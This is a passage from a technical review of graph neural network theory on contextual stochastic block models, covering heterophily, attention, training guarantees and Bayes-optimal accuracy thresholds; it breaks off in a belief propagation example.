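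Luan and colleagues objected that earlier work had concentrated on whether nodes of one class stay together and neglected the second requirement, that different classes stay apart. For example, two graphs might each have three equally large classes, with one sixth of all links staying within a class.

| Graph | Mix of class A (A, B, C) | Mix of class B | Mix of class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
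| Even | 1/6, 5/12, 5/12 | 5/12, 1/6, 5/12 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |

In the merging graph, averaging over neighbours moves the centres of A and B to the same point, a quarter of A's centre plus a quarter of B's plus half of C's. No classifier can separate the two classes afterwards, however many neighbours each node has and however well the original features separated them. In the even graph, all three centres stay distinct.

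Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, put a number on this. Their heterophilous stochastic block model lets every pair of classes have its own link probability. For classes k and t with mixes m_k and m_t, one averaging step multiplies the distance between the class centres, measured in units of the noise, by

$$F_{kt}=\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}\;\lVert m_k-m_t\rVert .$$

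Averaging helps separate a pair of classes when this gain is above 1. With two classes, the gain equals |γ|√D, the size of the graph signal λ. With D = 20, the merging graph has a gain of 0 for separating A from B and 1.94 for separating either from C. The even graph has a gain of 1.12 for every pair. Wang and colleagues call a pattern good if averaging helps every pair, bad if it helps none and mixed otherwise.

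The formula also shows that homophily and heterophily are symmetric only when there are two classes. With C classes, if a share h of links stays within a class and the rest spread evenly over the others, the gain is √D·|h − (1 − h)/(C − 1)|, which vanishes at h = 1/C. Perfect heterophily (h = 0) gives only √D/(C − 1), so with seven classes averaging needs more than 36 neighbours to help. With five classes and h = 0.1 it needs more than 64. If the links across classes in the synthetic graphs of Zhu and colleagues were spread fairly evenly, this could explain the GCN's 37%.

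### Testing the neighbour mix

Ma and colleagues tested their argument by adding links between classes to Cora and Citeseer. They drew each class's new links from a fixed target mix, for example half to one particular other class and half to another. As the share of links within a class fell from 81%, accuracy on Cora first dropped and then rose again. When the share was 25%, accuracy reached 86%, higher than on the original graph. They then drew a growing fraction of the new links at random instead of from the target mixes. With 40% random links the recovery was still visible on Cora, but with enough of them accuracy only fell.

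This confirms the mechanism, but the 86% is not evidence about real heterophilic graphs. The procedure chooses links using the true class of every node, including the test nodes, so each link added from a target mix carries label information into the graph.

The simulations by Wang and colleagues are more demanding because the patterns they compare look nearly the same. They generated 1,000 nodes in five classes, with 25 links per node. A share a of each class's links stayed within the class, 2a went to the next class, and the rest were split evenly among the other three. The features alone gave 71.1% accuracy. One averaging step gave 89.2% at a = 0.25, 71.8% at a = 0.20 and 59.9% at a = 0.18.

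Their formula predicts the ordering but overestimates the benefit of averaging. At a = 0.20 the gains lie between 1.20 and 1.37, so averaging should have helped every pair, but accuracy rose by less than one point. Like the condition of Ma and colleagues, the theorem leaves out the noise from the neighbours' random classes. In this simulation that noise adds about two thirds to the variance of the averaged features, which raises the break-even gain from 1 to about 1.3.

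Another theorem by Wang and colleagues nearly supplies the missing term. They let each node's mix deviate randomly from its class's mix, with variance δ², and found that this has the same effect as reducing the number of links from D to D/(1 + rδ²). For two classes, r is 2ζ²D, so the reduction is larger when the features are clearer. Sampling D neighbours at random gives δ² of order 1/D, and so a penalty of order ζ², as in the help condition. Nodes in real graphs deviate more than sampling alone would produce.

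They also repeated the averaging. After l rounds, the gain for two classes depends on the mix of nodes l steps away from each, and on how far apart those two mixes are relative to the distances between all classes. Absolute distances shrink towards zero, but the noise shrinks too. If the matrix of mixes is invertible, no pair's gain ever reaches zero. In the merging graph above, the matrix is not invertible, and A and B stay merged after any number of rounds. In the simulation, accuracy rose over the first few rounds and stayed high until nearly 50, then dropped because the differences between nodes became too small for 64-bit numbers to store. Greater numerical precision postponed the drop. The theorem requires D above √n·log n, about 218 for 1,000 nodes, so it does not cover the simulation, which had only 25 links per node.

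### Subtracting the neighbours instead

When most neighbours belong to the other class, one can also subtract the neighbours' mean feature from the node's own, which spectral work calls a high-pass filter. Up to sign, this is the same as giving the node a negative self-loop. Luan and colleagues compared subtraction with averaging and with the raw features on their two-class variant of the CSBM. They measured how distinguishable the classes are by the Bayes error, which is the share of nodes that a Bayes-optimal classifier gets wrong, and by the Jeffreys divergence. The Jeffreys divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two class distributions. It is harder to convert into an accuracy but has a formula that can be interpreted directly.

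If both classes have the same variance, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the centres divided by the variance. Averaging multiplies it by γ²D. Subtracting multiplies the distance by 1 − γ and the variance by 1 + 1/D. With five links per node, the best choice then depends on the share of links within a class:

| Links within a class | Best of the three |
|---|---|
| below 15% | average of the neighbours |
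| 15% to 45% | own feature minus that average |
| 45% to 72% | own feature alone |
| above 72% | average of the neighbours |

Luan and colleagues found the same order when one class had twice the variance of the other. They called averaging's poor performance in the middle range the "mid-homophily pitfall". Raising the variance of the noisier class to five times the other's widened the range in which raw features work best, and giving that class 25 links per node instead of five widened the range in which averaging works best. Their variant leaves out class noise, which makes averaging look better when ζ is large.

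The pitfall can be understood from pairs of nodes two steps apart. In a two-class graph, the share of these pairs in the same class is (1 + γ²)/2, which is lowest at γ = 0 and rises towards either extreme. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) generalises this to ℓ layers, where a GCN's sensitivity to the class signal follows the homophily between nodes 2ℓ steps apart.

### Real heterophilic graphs

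On real data, the share of links within a class is a poor guide to whether using the graph helps. Luan and colleagues compared two graph networks with their features-only counterparts on nine datasets. The GCN scored 9 points lower than its counterpart on Cornell, a graph of university web pages where 57% of links stay within a class, but 17 points higher on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages where only 28% do.

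They proposed checking directly instead, by drawing 500 labelled nodes, fitting a simple classifier once to raw and once to averaged features, and repeating this 100 times to see which does better. This predicted the winner in 17 of the 18 comparisons, whereas the usual homophily scores got at least five wrong. The test is practical, but we learn little from it about why averaging helps, because it works by trying out averaging on a sample.

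Much of the evidence for harmless heterophily came from two graphs built from Wikipedia, Chameleon and Squirrel. Ma and colleagues found that a GCN reached 68.0% accuracy on Chameleon, against 48.1% for the features alone, and 54.5% against 31.7% on Squirrel. On their four other heterophilic graphs, the GCN did worse than the features alone. But Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that more than half the nodes in each of the two graphs are duplicates, with the same links and the same web traffic, which defines the classes. One group in Chameleon has 92 of them. Some test nodes therefore have copies in the training set, and a network can classify them by matching their neighbourhoods to those of the copies.

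Without the duplicates, the GCN got 40.9% on Chameleon and 39.5% on Squirrel, and a features-only network got 36.7% and 36.6%. The GCN's remaining advantage on Chameleon is about as large as the variation between data splits. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports lower GCN accuracies on the cleaned graphs, 35.6% and 34.8%. Chameleon has 2,277 nodes, the same number as the Wikipedia network on which Baranwal and colleagues tested their convolution, so the duplicates probably affect those results too.

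The duplicates also complicate the real-data check by Wang and colleagues. On Squirrel their largest gain was 0.41, so averaging should have hurt every pair of classes, but the GCN beat a classifier that uses only the features by 24 points. They argued that features and links are correlated in real graphs and lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.2. Even then, Snap-patents counts as mixed with a smallest gain of 0.2198, while Chameleon counts as good with 0.2242. The clearest support for the theory comes from Actor, a graph of actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, where all gains were below 0.04 and averaging lowered accuracy by 5 points.

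Platonov and colleagues then collected new heterophilic graphs, on which standard networks almost always beat the ones designed for heterophily. The one design that consistently helped was keeping a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', as Zhu and colleagues had recommended.

### When the graph is about something else

The CSBM draws features and links from the same classes, so both always carry evidence about the labels. Ayday and colleagues note in their 2026 review that this may not hold in real data. Suppose friendships in a school follow year groups and the task is to predict which pupils play an instrument. The graph has strong groups, but if musicians are equally common in every year, γ is 0 for the classes being predicted, and averaging over friends removes the difference between the features of musicians and other pupils.

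*Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* (Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows that a GCN can fail even when homophily is perfect. The graph consists of two copies of Cora, features included, with one copy labelled class 1 and the other class 2. Every link stays within a class, but a GCN did no better than guessing. Each node has a twin in the other copy with the same features and the same surroundings, so message passing gives both the same output and misclassifies one of them. The GCN did well when random features replaced the copied ones, although random features contain no information about the class.

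Their explanation is an exact error formula for linear networks. It rests on the normalised Laplacian, the identity matrix minus the adjacency matrix scaled by the neighbour counts. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the nodes. An eigenvalue ω near 0 belongs to a pattern that changes little across links, and an eigenvalue of 2 to one that flips sign across every link. The targets are a linear function of hidden features plus noise. For each pattern i, let tᵢ be its strength in the hidden features, fᵢ its strength in the observed features, and g(ωᵢ) the factor by which one layer multiplies it. After ℓ layers, its strength in the network's representation is

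$$r_i = g(\omega_i)^{2\ell} f_i .$$

The final weights come from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Write c for the noise variance divided by the number of labelled nodes. If the true weights have no preferred direction, the expected squared error simplifies to

$$R=\sum_i \frac{c^2\,t_i + c\,r_i^2}{(r_i+c)^2}.$$

Each term is smallest when rᵢ = tᵢ, so the ideal network reproduces the strengths in the hidden features. Blocking a useful pattern increases the error much more than passing a useless one. When c = 0.01, a useful pattern with tᵢ = 1 adds about 0.01 to the error if the network passes it at full strength and 1 if the network blocks it. A useless pattern with tᵢ = 0 adds only about 0.01 even at full strength. With plenty of labels, the main danger is therefore losing a pattern that the labels depend on.

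In the doubled Cora graph, the labels depend on the pattern that is positive on one copy and negative on the other. This pattern has ω = 0, so a GCN passes it at full strength, but the features are identical on both copies and contain none of it. Since fᵢ = 0, the product rᵢ is 0 whatever the filter. Random features contain a little of every pattern, so the filter has something to pass on. Giving the classifier the scaled adjacency matrix and the features side by side also avoids the product.

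A misalignment score measures the part of the target that no choice of weights could recover from the representation. For a real dataset, one can compute it by using the labels as the target. Cora and Citeseer have low scores, and the GCN does well on both. On a Wikipedia dataset with a high score, the GCN did poorly and the side-by-side version did much better. The heterophilic datasets Squirrel and Chameleon do not have especially high scores, so misalignment and heterophily are separate problems.

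The formula also covers heterophily, but its prediction depends on the weight assumed for the self-loop. Ayday and colleagues give the GCN the filter g(ω) = 2 − ω, which corresponds to the scaled adjacency matrix plus the identity. A node's own features then weigh as much as all its neighbours' combined. This filter removes any pattern that changes sign across every link, so the theory predicts that a GCN mostly fails under heterophily. In the two-class calculation above, a node's own feature has a weight of only 1/(D + 1), so the same pattern survives almost intact.

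Even with the heavy self-loop, the filter weakens the fast-changing patterns without removing them if the largest eigenvalue is below 2, and the regression can scale them back up if c is small enough. In this case, Ayday and colleagues found numerically that the error falls as heterophily grows, for graphs whose eigenvalues lie symmetrically. When they added links between classes to Cora, accuracy fell at first and recovered once the largest eigenvalue had dropped far enough. This matches the curve that Ma and colleagues found and has the same weakness, because the labels determined which links to add.

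PPNP, a network based on the PageRank algorithm, keeps only patterns that change slowly across the graph. The related GPR-GNN learns its weights and also keeps some fast-changing patterns, which lowers its predicted error. Networks built on Chebyshev polynomials keep the slowest- and fastest-changing patterns but do poorly on those in between.

The formula assumes squared error, a linear network and labelled nodes whose features are representative of the whole graph. Its strongest assumption is that the main patterns in the features are eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. In the school example, whatever distinguishes the musicians would probably not match the eigenvectors of the friendship graph's Laplacian, so the formula would not give the error there. The misalignment score would still apply because it needs only the representation and the labels.

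## Nonlinear layers and attention

A linear GCN averages the features and then fits a linear classifier. Networks used in practice also apply nonlinear functions between layers, and some, called graph attention networks, compute a separate weight for each link. Papers on the block model make three kinds of claim about these additions. Some use Bayes' rule to derive the best way to use a neighbour's features. Others prove that good network weights exist, usually by writing them down. Very few prove that gradient descent, which adjusts the network weights step by step to reduce the training loss, finds good ones.

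### The best use of a neighbour's feature

Suppose again that one knows the direction v, so that each node j has a single number sⱼ = ζyⱼ plus noise of variance 1. By Bayes' rule, a node's own number adds xᵢ = 2ζsᵢ to the log-odds that its class is +1. A neighbour's number is only indirect evidence, because the neighbour may belong to either class. If yᵢ = +1, the probability of a link to node j together with the number sⱼ is proportional to p·exp(xⱼ) + q. If yᵢ = −1, it is proportional to q·exp(xⱼ) + p. The neighbour therefore adds

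$$M(x_j)=\log\frac{p\,e^{x_j}+q}{q\,e^{x_j}+p}$$

to the log-odds. However large xⱼ becomes, M stays between −log(p/q) and log(p/q) in a homophilic graph. Even certainty about a neighbour's class is worth no more than the link itself. With p = 4q, a neighbour can never shift the odds by more than a factor of four.

Wei, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Non-linearity in Graph Neural Networks from the Perspective of Bayesian Inference*, replaced each sum in this fraction with the larger of its two terms. With L = log(p/q), this gives

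$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j+L)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-L)-L .$$

For p > q, the function returns xⱼ if it lies between −L and L, and the nearer limit otherwise. For p < q, it returns the negative of that value. For p = q, it is zero, so the neighbours contribute nothing. Two ReLU units per node are enough to compute it.

Taking the larger term finds the most probable joint assignment of classes to the node and its neighbours, whereas taking the sum minimises the error on the node itself. The two versions have the same limits but differ for weak features, where M(x) is close to γx and the clipped version leaves x unchanged. Both apply the nonlinear function to each neighbour's features before summing, and neither limits the node's own evidence. Repeating the exact version over many steps gives belief propagation, the algorithm behind the best achievable accuracy.

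### How much the clipping gains

If 2ζ is much smaller than log(p/q), the limits almost never apply, so the clipped rule acts as a linear rule. Wei and colleagues proved that its signal-to-noise ratio then approaches that of the best linear rule, which adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own with a tuned weight. If ζ is only bounded, the two ratios are of the same order. Both results assume that γ²D grows faster than log² n.

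For larger ζ, the gain is easy to calculate when γ is small and D is large. The combined squared signal from the node and its neighbours is then ζ² + γ²D·r, where r measures how much information about a neighbour's class the rule can use and would be 1 if the neighbours' classes were known. For the best linear rule, r is ζ²/(1 + ζ²). For the exact rule, r is the mean of tanh(ζ² + ζz) over standard Gaussian z.

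| ζ | r, best linear rule | r, exact rule | Gain, as extra neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 11% |

So the nonlinearity helps at most as much as adding about 17% more neighbours would, which is consistent with the common observation that linear GCNs perform nearly as well as nonlinear ones on node classification.

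According to Wei and colleagues' theorem, the clipped rule's signal-to-noise ratio exceeds the best linear rule's by an unbounded factor when features are clear, with ζ growing without limit but more slowly than log n. The table shows no such gap, since both columns approach 1. An unbounded gap does appear if one treats the number of neighbours in each class as fixed. Clipping removes almost all the feature noise when features are clear, but it cannot remove the noise from the neighbours' random classes, which dominates for large ζ.

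The simulations by Wei and colleagues don't settle the matter, because their linear rule gives every neighbour the same weight as the node itself. In the simulation with informative features, a graph of 100,000 nodes has about 3,000 links per node, γ = 0.05 and ζ ≈ 5.4. Using the features alone would misclassify almost no nodes. The formulas for plain averaging give an error of about 0.2%, because 3,000 barely informative neighbours outweigh the node's own feature. Clipping prevents this, but so would a smaller weight on the neighbours. Wei and colleagues tried other constant weights and reached the same conclusions, but on a graph this dense the weight would have to shrink as the graph grows.

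They also trained both rules on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, after replacing the papers' words with artificial Gaussian features. The nonlinear rule did clearly better only when the features were very informative. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule also clips each coordinate of a node's own features. This second nonlinearity helped even when features were weak.

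### Convolutions after a nonlinear layer

Nonlinear layers bring only a small gain in the standard CSBM because a linear boundary is already the best way to separate two Gaussian classes. *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2022) studies features for which no linear boundary works. One class has clusters at μ and −μ and the other at ν and −ν, with μ and ν perpendicular and equally long, so both classes have mean zero. A convolution in the first layer does severe damage here because it averages neighbours from opposite clusters of the same class, whose features cancel.

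A network with one hidden ReLU layer can instead compute the difference between the absolute values of the projections on ν and on μ, which is positive for most nodes of one class and negative for most of the other. Averaging this quantity over neighbours is useful. If δ is the distance between μ and ν in units of the noise, the thresholds for classifying every node correctly are:

| Network | Links per node | Sufficient δ, up to constants |
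|---|---|---|
| No convolution | – | slightly above √(log n) |
| One convolution, in layer 2 or 3 | at least log² n | √(log n)/D^(1/4) |
| Two convolutions, anywhere in layers 2 and 3 | at least √n·log n | √(log n)/n^(1/4) |

Averaging lowers the threshold by a factor of √D in the standard model, but only by D^(1/4) here. When a cluster lies a small distance δ from zero, taking absolute values makes its positive and negative deviations nearly cancel, so the mean shifts only by order δ². Averaging reduces the noise to about 1/√D, so δ² must exceed about 1/√D, which means δ must exceed about D^(-1/4). With 10,000 links per node, the threshold therefore falls tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

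The theorem's guarantee depends only on the number of convolutions, provided none is in the first layer. Two in the second layer, two in the third, or one in each give the same guarantee. In experiments on the three citation graphs, networks with the same number of convolutions also had similar accuracy regardless of placement, and two convolutions did better than one. However, those graphs are much sparser than the theorem requires. For a graph of Cora's size, it requires about 400 links per node, and Cora has four. Baranwal and colleagues also point out that they prove only a minimum improvement and have no matching proof of what convolutions cannot do. The proof also takes its weights from the formula for the best classifier, which is available to the network's designer but not to a training algorithm.

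### Attention when the features are clear, and when they are not

A graph convolution with attention replaces the equal weights of an average with

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\exp\Psi(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp\Psi(x_i,x_k)},$$

where Nᵢ contains node i and its neighbours and Ψ is a small trained network that takes the features of both ends of a link. The new representation of node i is the sum of its neighbours' features with weights cᵢⱼ. The hope is that Ψ will be large on links within a class and small on links across classes, so that the average leaves out the misleading neighbours.

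Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, asked when attention can tell links within a class from links across classes on the CSBM. Doing so requires checking whether sᵢ and sⱼ have the same sign. On a plane with axes sᵢ and sⱼ, links within a class cluster in two opposite corners and links across classes in the other two, so no straight line separates the two kinds. The original graph attention network uses a one-layer Ψ, which cannot tell them apart, but a two-layer Ψ can. The one they construct is proportional to the smaller of |sᵢ| and |sⱼ|, with a plus sign if the signs of sᵢ and sⱼ agree and a minus sign if they differ.

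When ζ is far above √(log n), this Ψ separates all the links, so the weights on unwanted links become negligible and the network classifies every node correctly, even if p and q are almost equal. But at that feature strength, a linear classifier that ignores the graph also classifies every node correctly, as proved in the same section.

For weaker features, they show that any Ψ that reads only the features at a link's two ends mislabels at least a share 2Φ(−ζ)² of the links across classes, which is 5% for ζ = 1. The true share is higher. When p = q, the best possible rule compares signs and gets 27% of the links wrong for ζ = 1.

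They also proved that in the original architecture, with ζ and the learned weights bounded, nearly every node gives most of its neighbours an attention weight of order 1/|Nᵢ|, as in a plain average. They read this as attention reducing to ordinary convolution. But the theorem determines the attention weights only up to constant factors, so it allows same-class links to get three times the weight of the others, which would be a large improvement. Their Conjecture 11 is that every attention network fails below the feature strength at which plain convolution fails. This is hard to prove because the attention weights depend on the same noisy features that they multiply.

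Fountoulakis and colleagues considered a Ψ that is given the type of every link, independently of the node features. This perfect information lowers the feature strength below which the network misclassifies some nodes from order √(log n/D)/|γ| to order √(log n/D), but does not remove the threshold. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) studies a model in which such information could come from the data, because every link has its own Gaussian feature vector, centred on one point for links within a class and on the opposite point for links across classes.

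Their most practical result concerns noisy graphs. Scaling Ψ up makes a node's weights on itself and on neighbours whose features agree with its own exponentially larger than its other weights, and the output then always has the sign of the node's own feature. Scaling Ψ down to zero gives the plain average. The best attention network is therefore at least as accurate as the better of plain convolution and a linear classifier on the features. On the graph with D = 10, γ = 0.3 and ζ = 3, where averaging lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 89%, attention could avoid the loss. This again shows only that suitable weights exist. In the experiments, including those on real graphs, Fountoulakis and colleagues set the weights by formula and used the true labels to shift the class means of the real features.

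### Where attention beats plain averaging

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, simplified Ψ further, to a constant t if the two features have the same sign and −t if not. The value of t controls how strongly the network discriminates between neighbours, and t = 0 is plain averaging. They compared the feature signal before and after one layer. If ζ is far above √(log n) and γ tends to zero, the signal after the layer rises steadily with t. If ζ tends to zero and γ does not, raising t lowers it, so plain averaging is best.

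The harm comes from the node's own noise. If a node's feature is almost pure noise and happens to be positive, attention gives its positive neighbours more weight, so the weighted mean is also positive, at about 0.8·tanh(t). With t = 1 that is 0.6, however many neighbours the node has, whereas plain averaging over 100 neighbours would leave noise of only 0.1. Attention thus mostly reproduces the guess based on the node's own feature. The Bayesian rule avoids this because a neighbour's contribution M(xⱼ) does not depend on xᵢ.

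The theory again favours attention in a regime where the graph is not needed. In the supporting simulation, with 3,000 nodes, ζ is about 5.7, and a classifier using features alone would almost certainly get every node right. A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with several layers can classify every node with ζ only slightly above √(log n)/n^(1/3), which tends to zero, on a graph with D of order log² n and p/q constant. The construction uses plain convolutions until the signal has passed √(log n) and attention only after that. By then the sign of the representation already gives the class, so the plain layers are enough for this result. A recovery result that Fountoulakis and colleagues cite also implies that the two groups in such a graph can be found without any features, which are then needed only to tell which group is which.

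Attention can still be useful between these extremes, where there is little theory. Ma, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that for ζ between 1 and √(log n), on a graph with a clear edge signal, a small t may help. In this range, their tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are more informative than the theorems. A two-layer attention network beat a GCN on the original features and with a little added noise, but fell behind with a lot of added noise. A network with a plain convolution first and attention second stayed accurate at every noise level. That order makes sense because the convolution reduces noise in the features that the attention layer uses to compare nodes.

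### What gradient descent finds

None of these theorems covers training. *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) analyses the training of a two-layer nonlinear GCN on a stochastic block model. Unlike in the CSBM, each node's features form two blocks of d numbers, one equal to yμ with no noise and the other pure noise. A network that has learned μ can classify any node, so the difficulty is entirely in learning μ instead of memorising the noise vectors of the training nodes.

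They wrote each weight vector as the sum of its starting value, a multiple of μ and multiples of the training nodes' noise vectors, and tracked these multiples through training. The activation is a power of ReLU, max(0, z)ʳ with r > 2, so whichever component responds more strongly at the start grows faster. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the signal by about γ, a constant, but shrinks the noise vectors by a factor of about √D. The signal component therefore grows faster than the noise components in the first stage of training. The gap persists in the second stage, while the training loss falls towards zero.

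Write R for the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise. Without a graph, the network learns the signal if n·Rʳ exceeds 1, up to logarithmic factors. With a graph, the condition is

$$n\,R^{\,r}\,(2D)^{(r-2)/2}\gtrsim 1 .$$

Between the two thresholds, gradient descent drives the training loss to nearly zero with or without the graph, but only the GCN has a small test loss. For r = 3, the graph lowers the required R by a factor of (2D)^(1/6), which is a factor of 2 when each node has D = 32 links.

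The proof requires restrictive assumptions. The graph must be homophilic, with γ constant and at least about √(n log n) links per node, which is roughly 146 for a graph of Cora's size. Only the first layer is trained. The number of features must be at least of order n⁴, or almost four billion for the 250 nodes in the main simulation. That simulation used only d = 500, yet the GCN still reached nearly zero test error, while the features-only network fitted the training nodes and failed on new ones. The effect evidently holds under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

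*Quantifying the Optimization and Generalization Advantages of Graph Neural Networks* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the test loss of a nonlinear GCN after gradient descent on a random graph with planted classes. Ayday and colleagues are therefore wrong, taken literally, when they write in their May 2026 review that, among trained networks, only linear GCNs have statistical guarantees. They are right in the narrower sense, which they also state, that nobody has precise error rates for a trained nonlinear network on the CSBM. Huang and colleagues show that the test loss is small on one side of a threshold but do not give its value, and their features lack the noise along the class direction that makes the CSBM's error non-zero.

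Other work on training does not fill the gap. *Learning Graph Neural Networks with Approximate Gradient Descent* (Li, Zou and Zhong, 2020) gives an algorithm that provably converges to the true parameters of a network with one hidden layer, but the guarantee assumes that such parameters exist and is not about block models. *Convergence of gradient based training for linear Graph Neural Networks* (2025) is about linear networks.

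Another approach is to let the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Training then becomes regression with a fixed measure of similarity between nodes, the neural tangent kernel, which researchers have derived for GCNs. Ayday and colleagues suggest calculating the error of this regression on the CSBM. This calculation needs the width and the graph to grow together, but existing proofs hold one fixed while the other grows. Ayday and colleagues consider the field's central open problem to be calculating the error of a trained nonlinear network on a sparse CSBM when some labels are known.

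## The best accuracy any method can reach

A GCN classifies 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, but nobody knows whether the best possible method would get 85% or 95%. That depends on the exact relation between a paper's topic, words and citations, which is unknown. The CSBM specifies the corresponding relation between a node's label, features and edges. For graphs drawn from it, we can therefore calculate the best possible accuracy and measure how far a trained network falls short, even if the network is nonlinear and nobody can derive its error mathematically.

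Until 2011, researchers studying the plain stochastic block model compared their algorithms for finding the groups only with one another. That year, Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová conjectured the best accuracy that any fast algorithm can reach. In 2023, Duranthon and Zdeborová observed that people testing graph neural networks on the CSBM were still comparing them only with other networks, and set out to find the best achievable accuracy for that model.

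### The optimal classifier

The optimal method applies Bayes' rule to all nodes at once. Let y be an assignment of classes to every node. If y contradicts a known label, its posterior probability is zero. Otherwise it is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{2n(1+\mu)}\Big\lVert \sum_i y_i x_i\Big\rVert^2\right)\prod_{i<j}P(A_{ij}\mid y_i,y_j).$$

The product is the probability of the observed links and missing links under y. The exponential is the contribution of the features after averaging over all possible positions of the class centres. It is larger for assignments where the vectors yᵢxᵢ point in a common direction, because their sum is then longer.

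For each node, one then adds up the probabilities of all assignments that put it in class +1, and chooses that class if the total is above one half. No other rule has a higher expected accuracy, so the accuracy of this rule is called Bayes-optimal. Computing the sum directly is infeasible because the number of possible assignments for a two-class graph with as many nodes as Cora has 816 digits.

### Finding the classes without labels

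Suppose first that no labels are known. The most one can hope for is to split the nodes into the right two groups, without knowing which group is which. Deshpande and colleagues conjectured that a method can do better than chance if and only if

$$\lambda^2+\frac{\mu^2}{\alpha}>1 .$$

They derived this with the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and proved it in the limit of many links per node. Lu and Sen then proved it for every D above 1, the point at which a random graph acquires a connected piece containing a fixed share of its nodes. Below the threshold, no method can find groups that correlate with the true ones, however long it runs, or even reliably tell whether the data contain groups. Above it, Lu and Sen's estimator can find such groups by counting paths through the data that mix steps along links with steps through shared features, in the ratio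 λ² to μ²/α, though it is too slow to be practical.

The links contribute λ², as expected from the signal-to-noise ratio of a neighbourhood. If one knew the direction v that separates the classes, the features would beat guessing however weak their signal, and there would be no threshold. Without labels, one has to estimate v from the same features used to classify the nodes. Each entry of the feature matrix contains a signal of variance μ/n. Estimating one coordinate of the class centre pools the entries of n nodes, which gives a total signal variance of μ. Classifying one node pools its m entries, which gives mμ/n, or μ/α.

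Deshpande and colleagues followed a rough guess through this loop. Let a be the average product of a node's score and its true class, and b the corresponding quantity for the class centre. As long as both are small, one round of their algorithm changes them to

$$a'=\lambda^2 a+\frac{\mu}{\alpha}\,b,\qquad b'=\mu\, a .$$

With features alone, each round uses the current guess of the node labels to estimate the centre, then uses that estimate to update the labels. The guess improves only if μ²/α is above 1. Links add λ² to this quantity in each round, so the estimates of the labels and the centre improve together exactly when λ² + μ²/α is above 1.

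For example, suppose there are 10,000 nodes with 2,500 features each, so that α = 4, and μ = 1.5, which makes ζ = 0.61. Each node has 25 links on average, 58% of them within its class, so γ = 0.16 and λ = 0.8. Someone who knew v could classify 73% of the nodes correctly from the features. Without labels, the features contribute 0.56 and the links 0.64, so no method could find the groups from either alone. Together they contribute 1.20, which makes the groups detectable. Near the start, each round raises a by about 13% and the standard deviation of the scores by only about 7%, so the signal gradually grows relative to the noise. If the share of links within a class fell from 58% to 56%, λ would be 0.6 and the sum 0.92, and no method could detect the groups.

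The threshold is visible even on small graphs. When Deshpande and colleagues ran their algorithm on graphs with 800 nodes, 1,000 features and five links per node, it found the groups above the predicted curve and almost nothing below it.

### What known labels change

Without labels, a score of zero for every node is a fixed point, because the estimated class centre is then zero, the neighbours provide no evidence, and the next scores are zero again. Below the threshold, small deviations from this fixed point die out. When a constant share of the labels is known, all-zero scores are no longer a fixed point, because the labelled nodes always give the estimated centre a direction and provide some evidence about their neighbours' classes.

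When D grows with n, Duranthon and Zdeborová track this with a few scalar equations. Let q be the average agreement between the estimated and true classes over all nodes, counting 1 for each labelled node, and let s be the squared signal that reaches an unlabelled node. Then

$$s=\lambda^2 q+\frac{\mu^2}{\alpha}\,\frac{q}{1+\mu q},\qquad q=\rho+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\tanh\left(s+\sqrt{s}\,z\right),$$

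where z is a standard Gaussian variable, and the best accuracy on unlabelled nodes is Φ(√s). If ρ = 0, then q = 0 always solves these equations, and a second solution splits off from it when λ² + μ²/α passes 1. If ρ is above zero, q is at least ρ, so s is positive and the accuracy exceeds one half for any signal, however weak.

Solving the equations for the example above, at both values of λ, gives these best accuracies:

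| Share of labels known | λ = 0.8 (sum 1.20) | λ = 0.6 (sum 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 50% |
| 1% | 66% | 59% |
| 5% | 70% | 64% |
| 10% | 72% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% |

Labels help most below the threshold, where the first hundred raise the best achievable accuracy from 50% to 59%. The equations are a good guide here because about 20 links per node are enough for them to work well at n = 10,000.

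They also show how quickly the last errors disappear as the graph signal grows. For large λ, q tends to 1 and s to λ² plus a constant. The share of misclassified nodes then falls roughly like exp(−λ²/2). In general, one defines the rate τ of a method by

$$\log(1-\text{accuracy})\approx-\tau\lambda^2\quad\text{for large }\lambda,$$

and the optimal rate is 1/2 on an undirected graph. In their 2025 paper Duranthon and Zdeborová give it as 1, because their λ is that of a directed graph. The features don't affect the rate. They only multiply the remaining error by a constant. A trained one-layer GCN reaches at most half the optimal rate, so when the optimum misclassifies one node in 10,000, such a network misclassifies about one in 100 or more.

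### Belief propagation on five nodes

To find the optimal classes on a graph with few links, one can use belief propagation. It repeats the Bayesian rule from the previous section, by which a neighbour with log-odds x adds M(x) to a node's own log-odds. Take p = 4q and the following tree, where positive log-odds favour class +1:

| Node | Linked to | Log-odds from its own data |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | −0.2 |
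| B | A, D, E | −1.0 |
| C | A | 0.3 |
| D | B | label +1 |
| E | B | label +1 |

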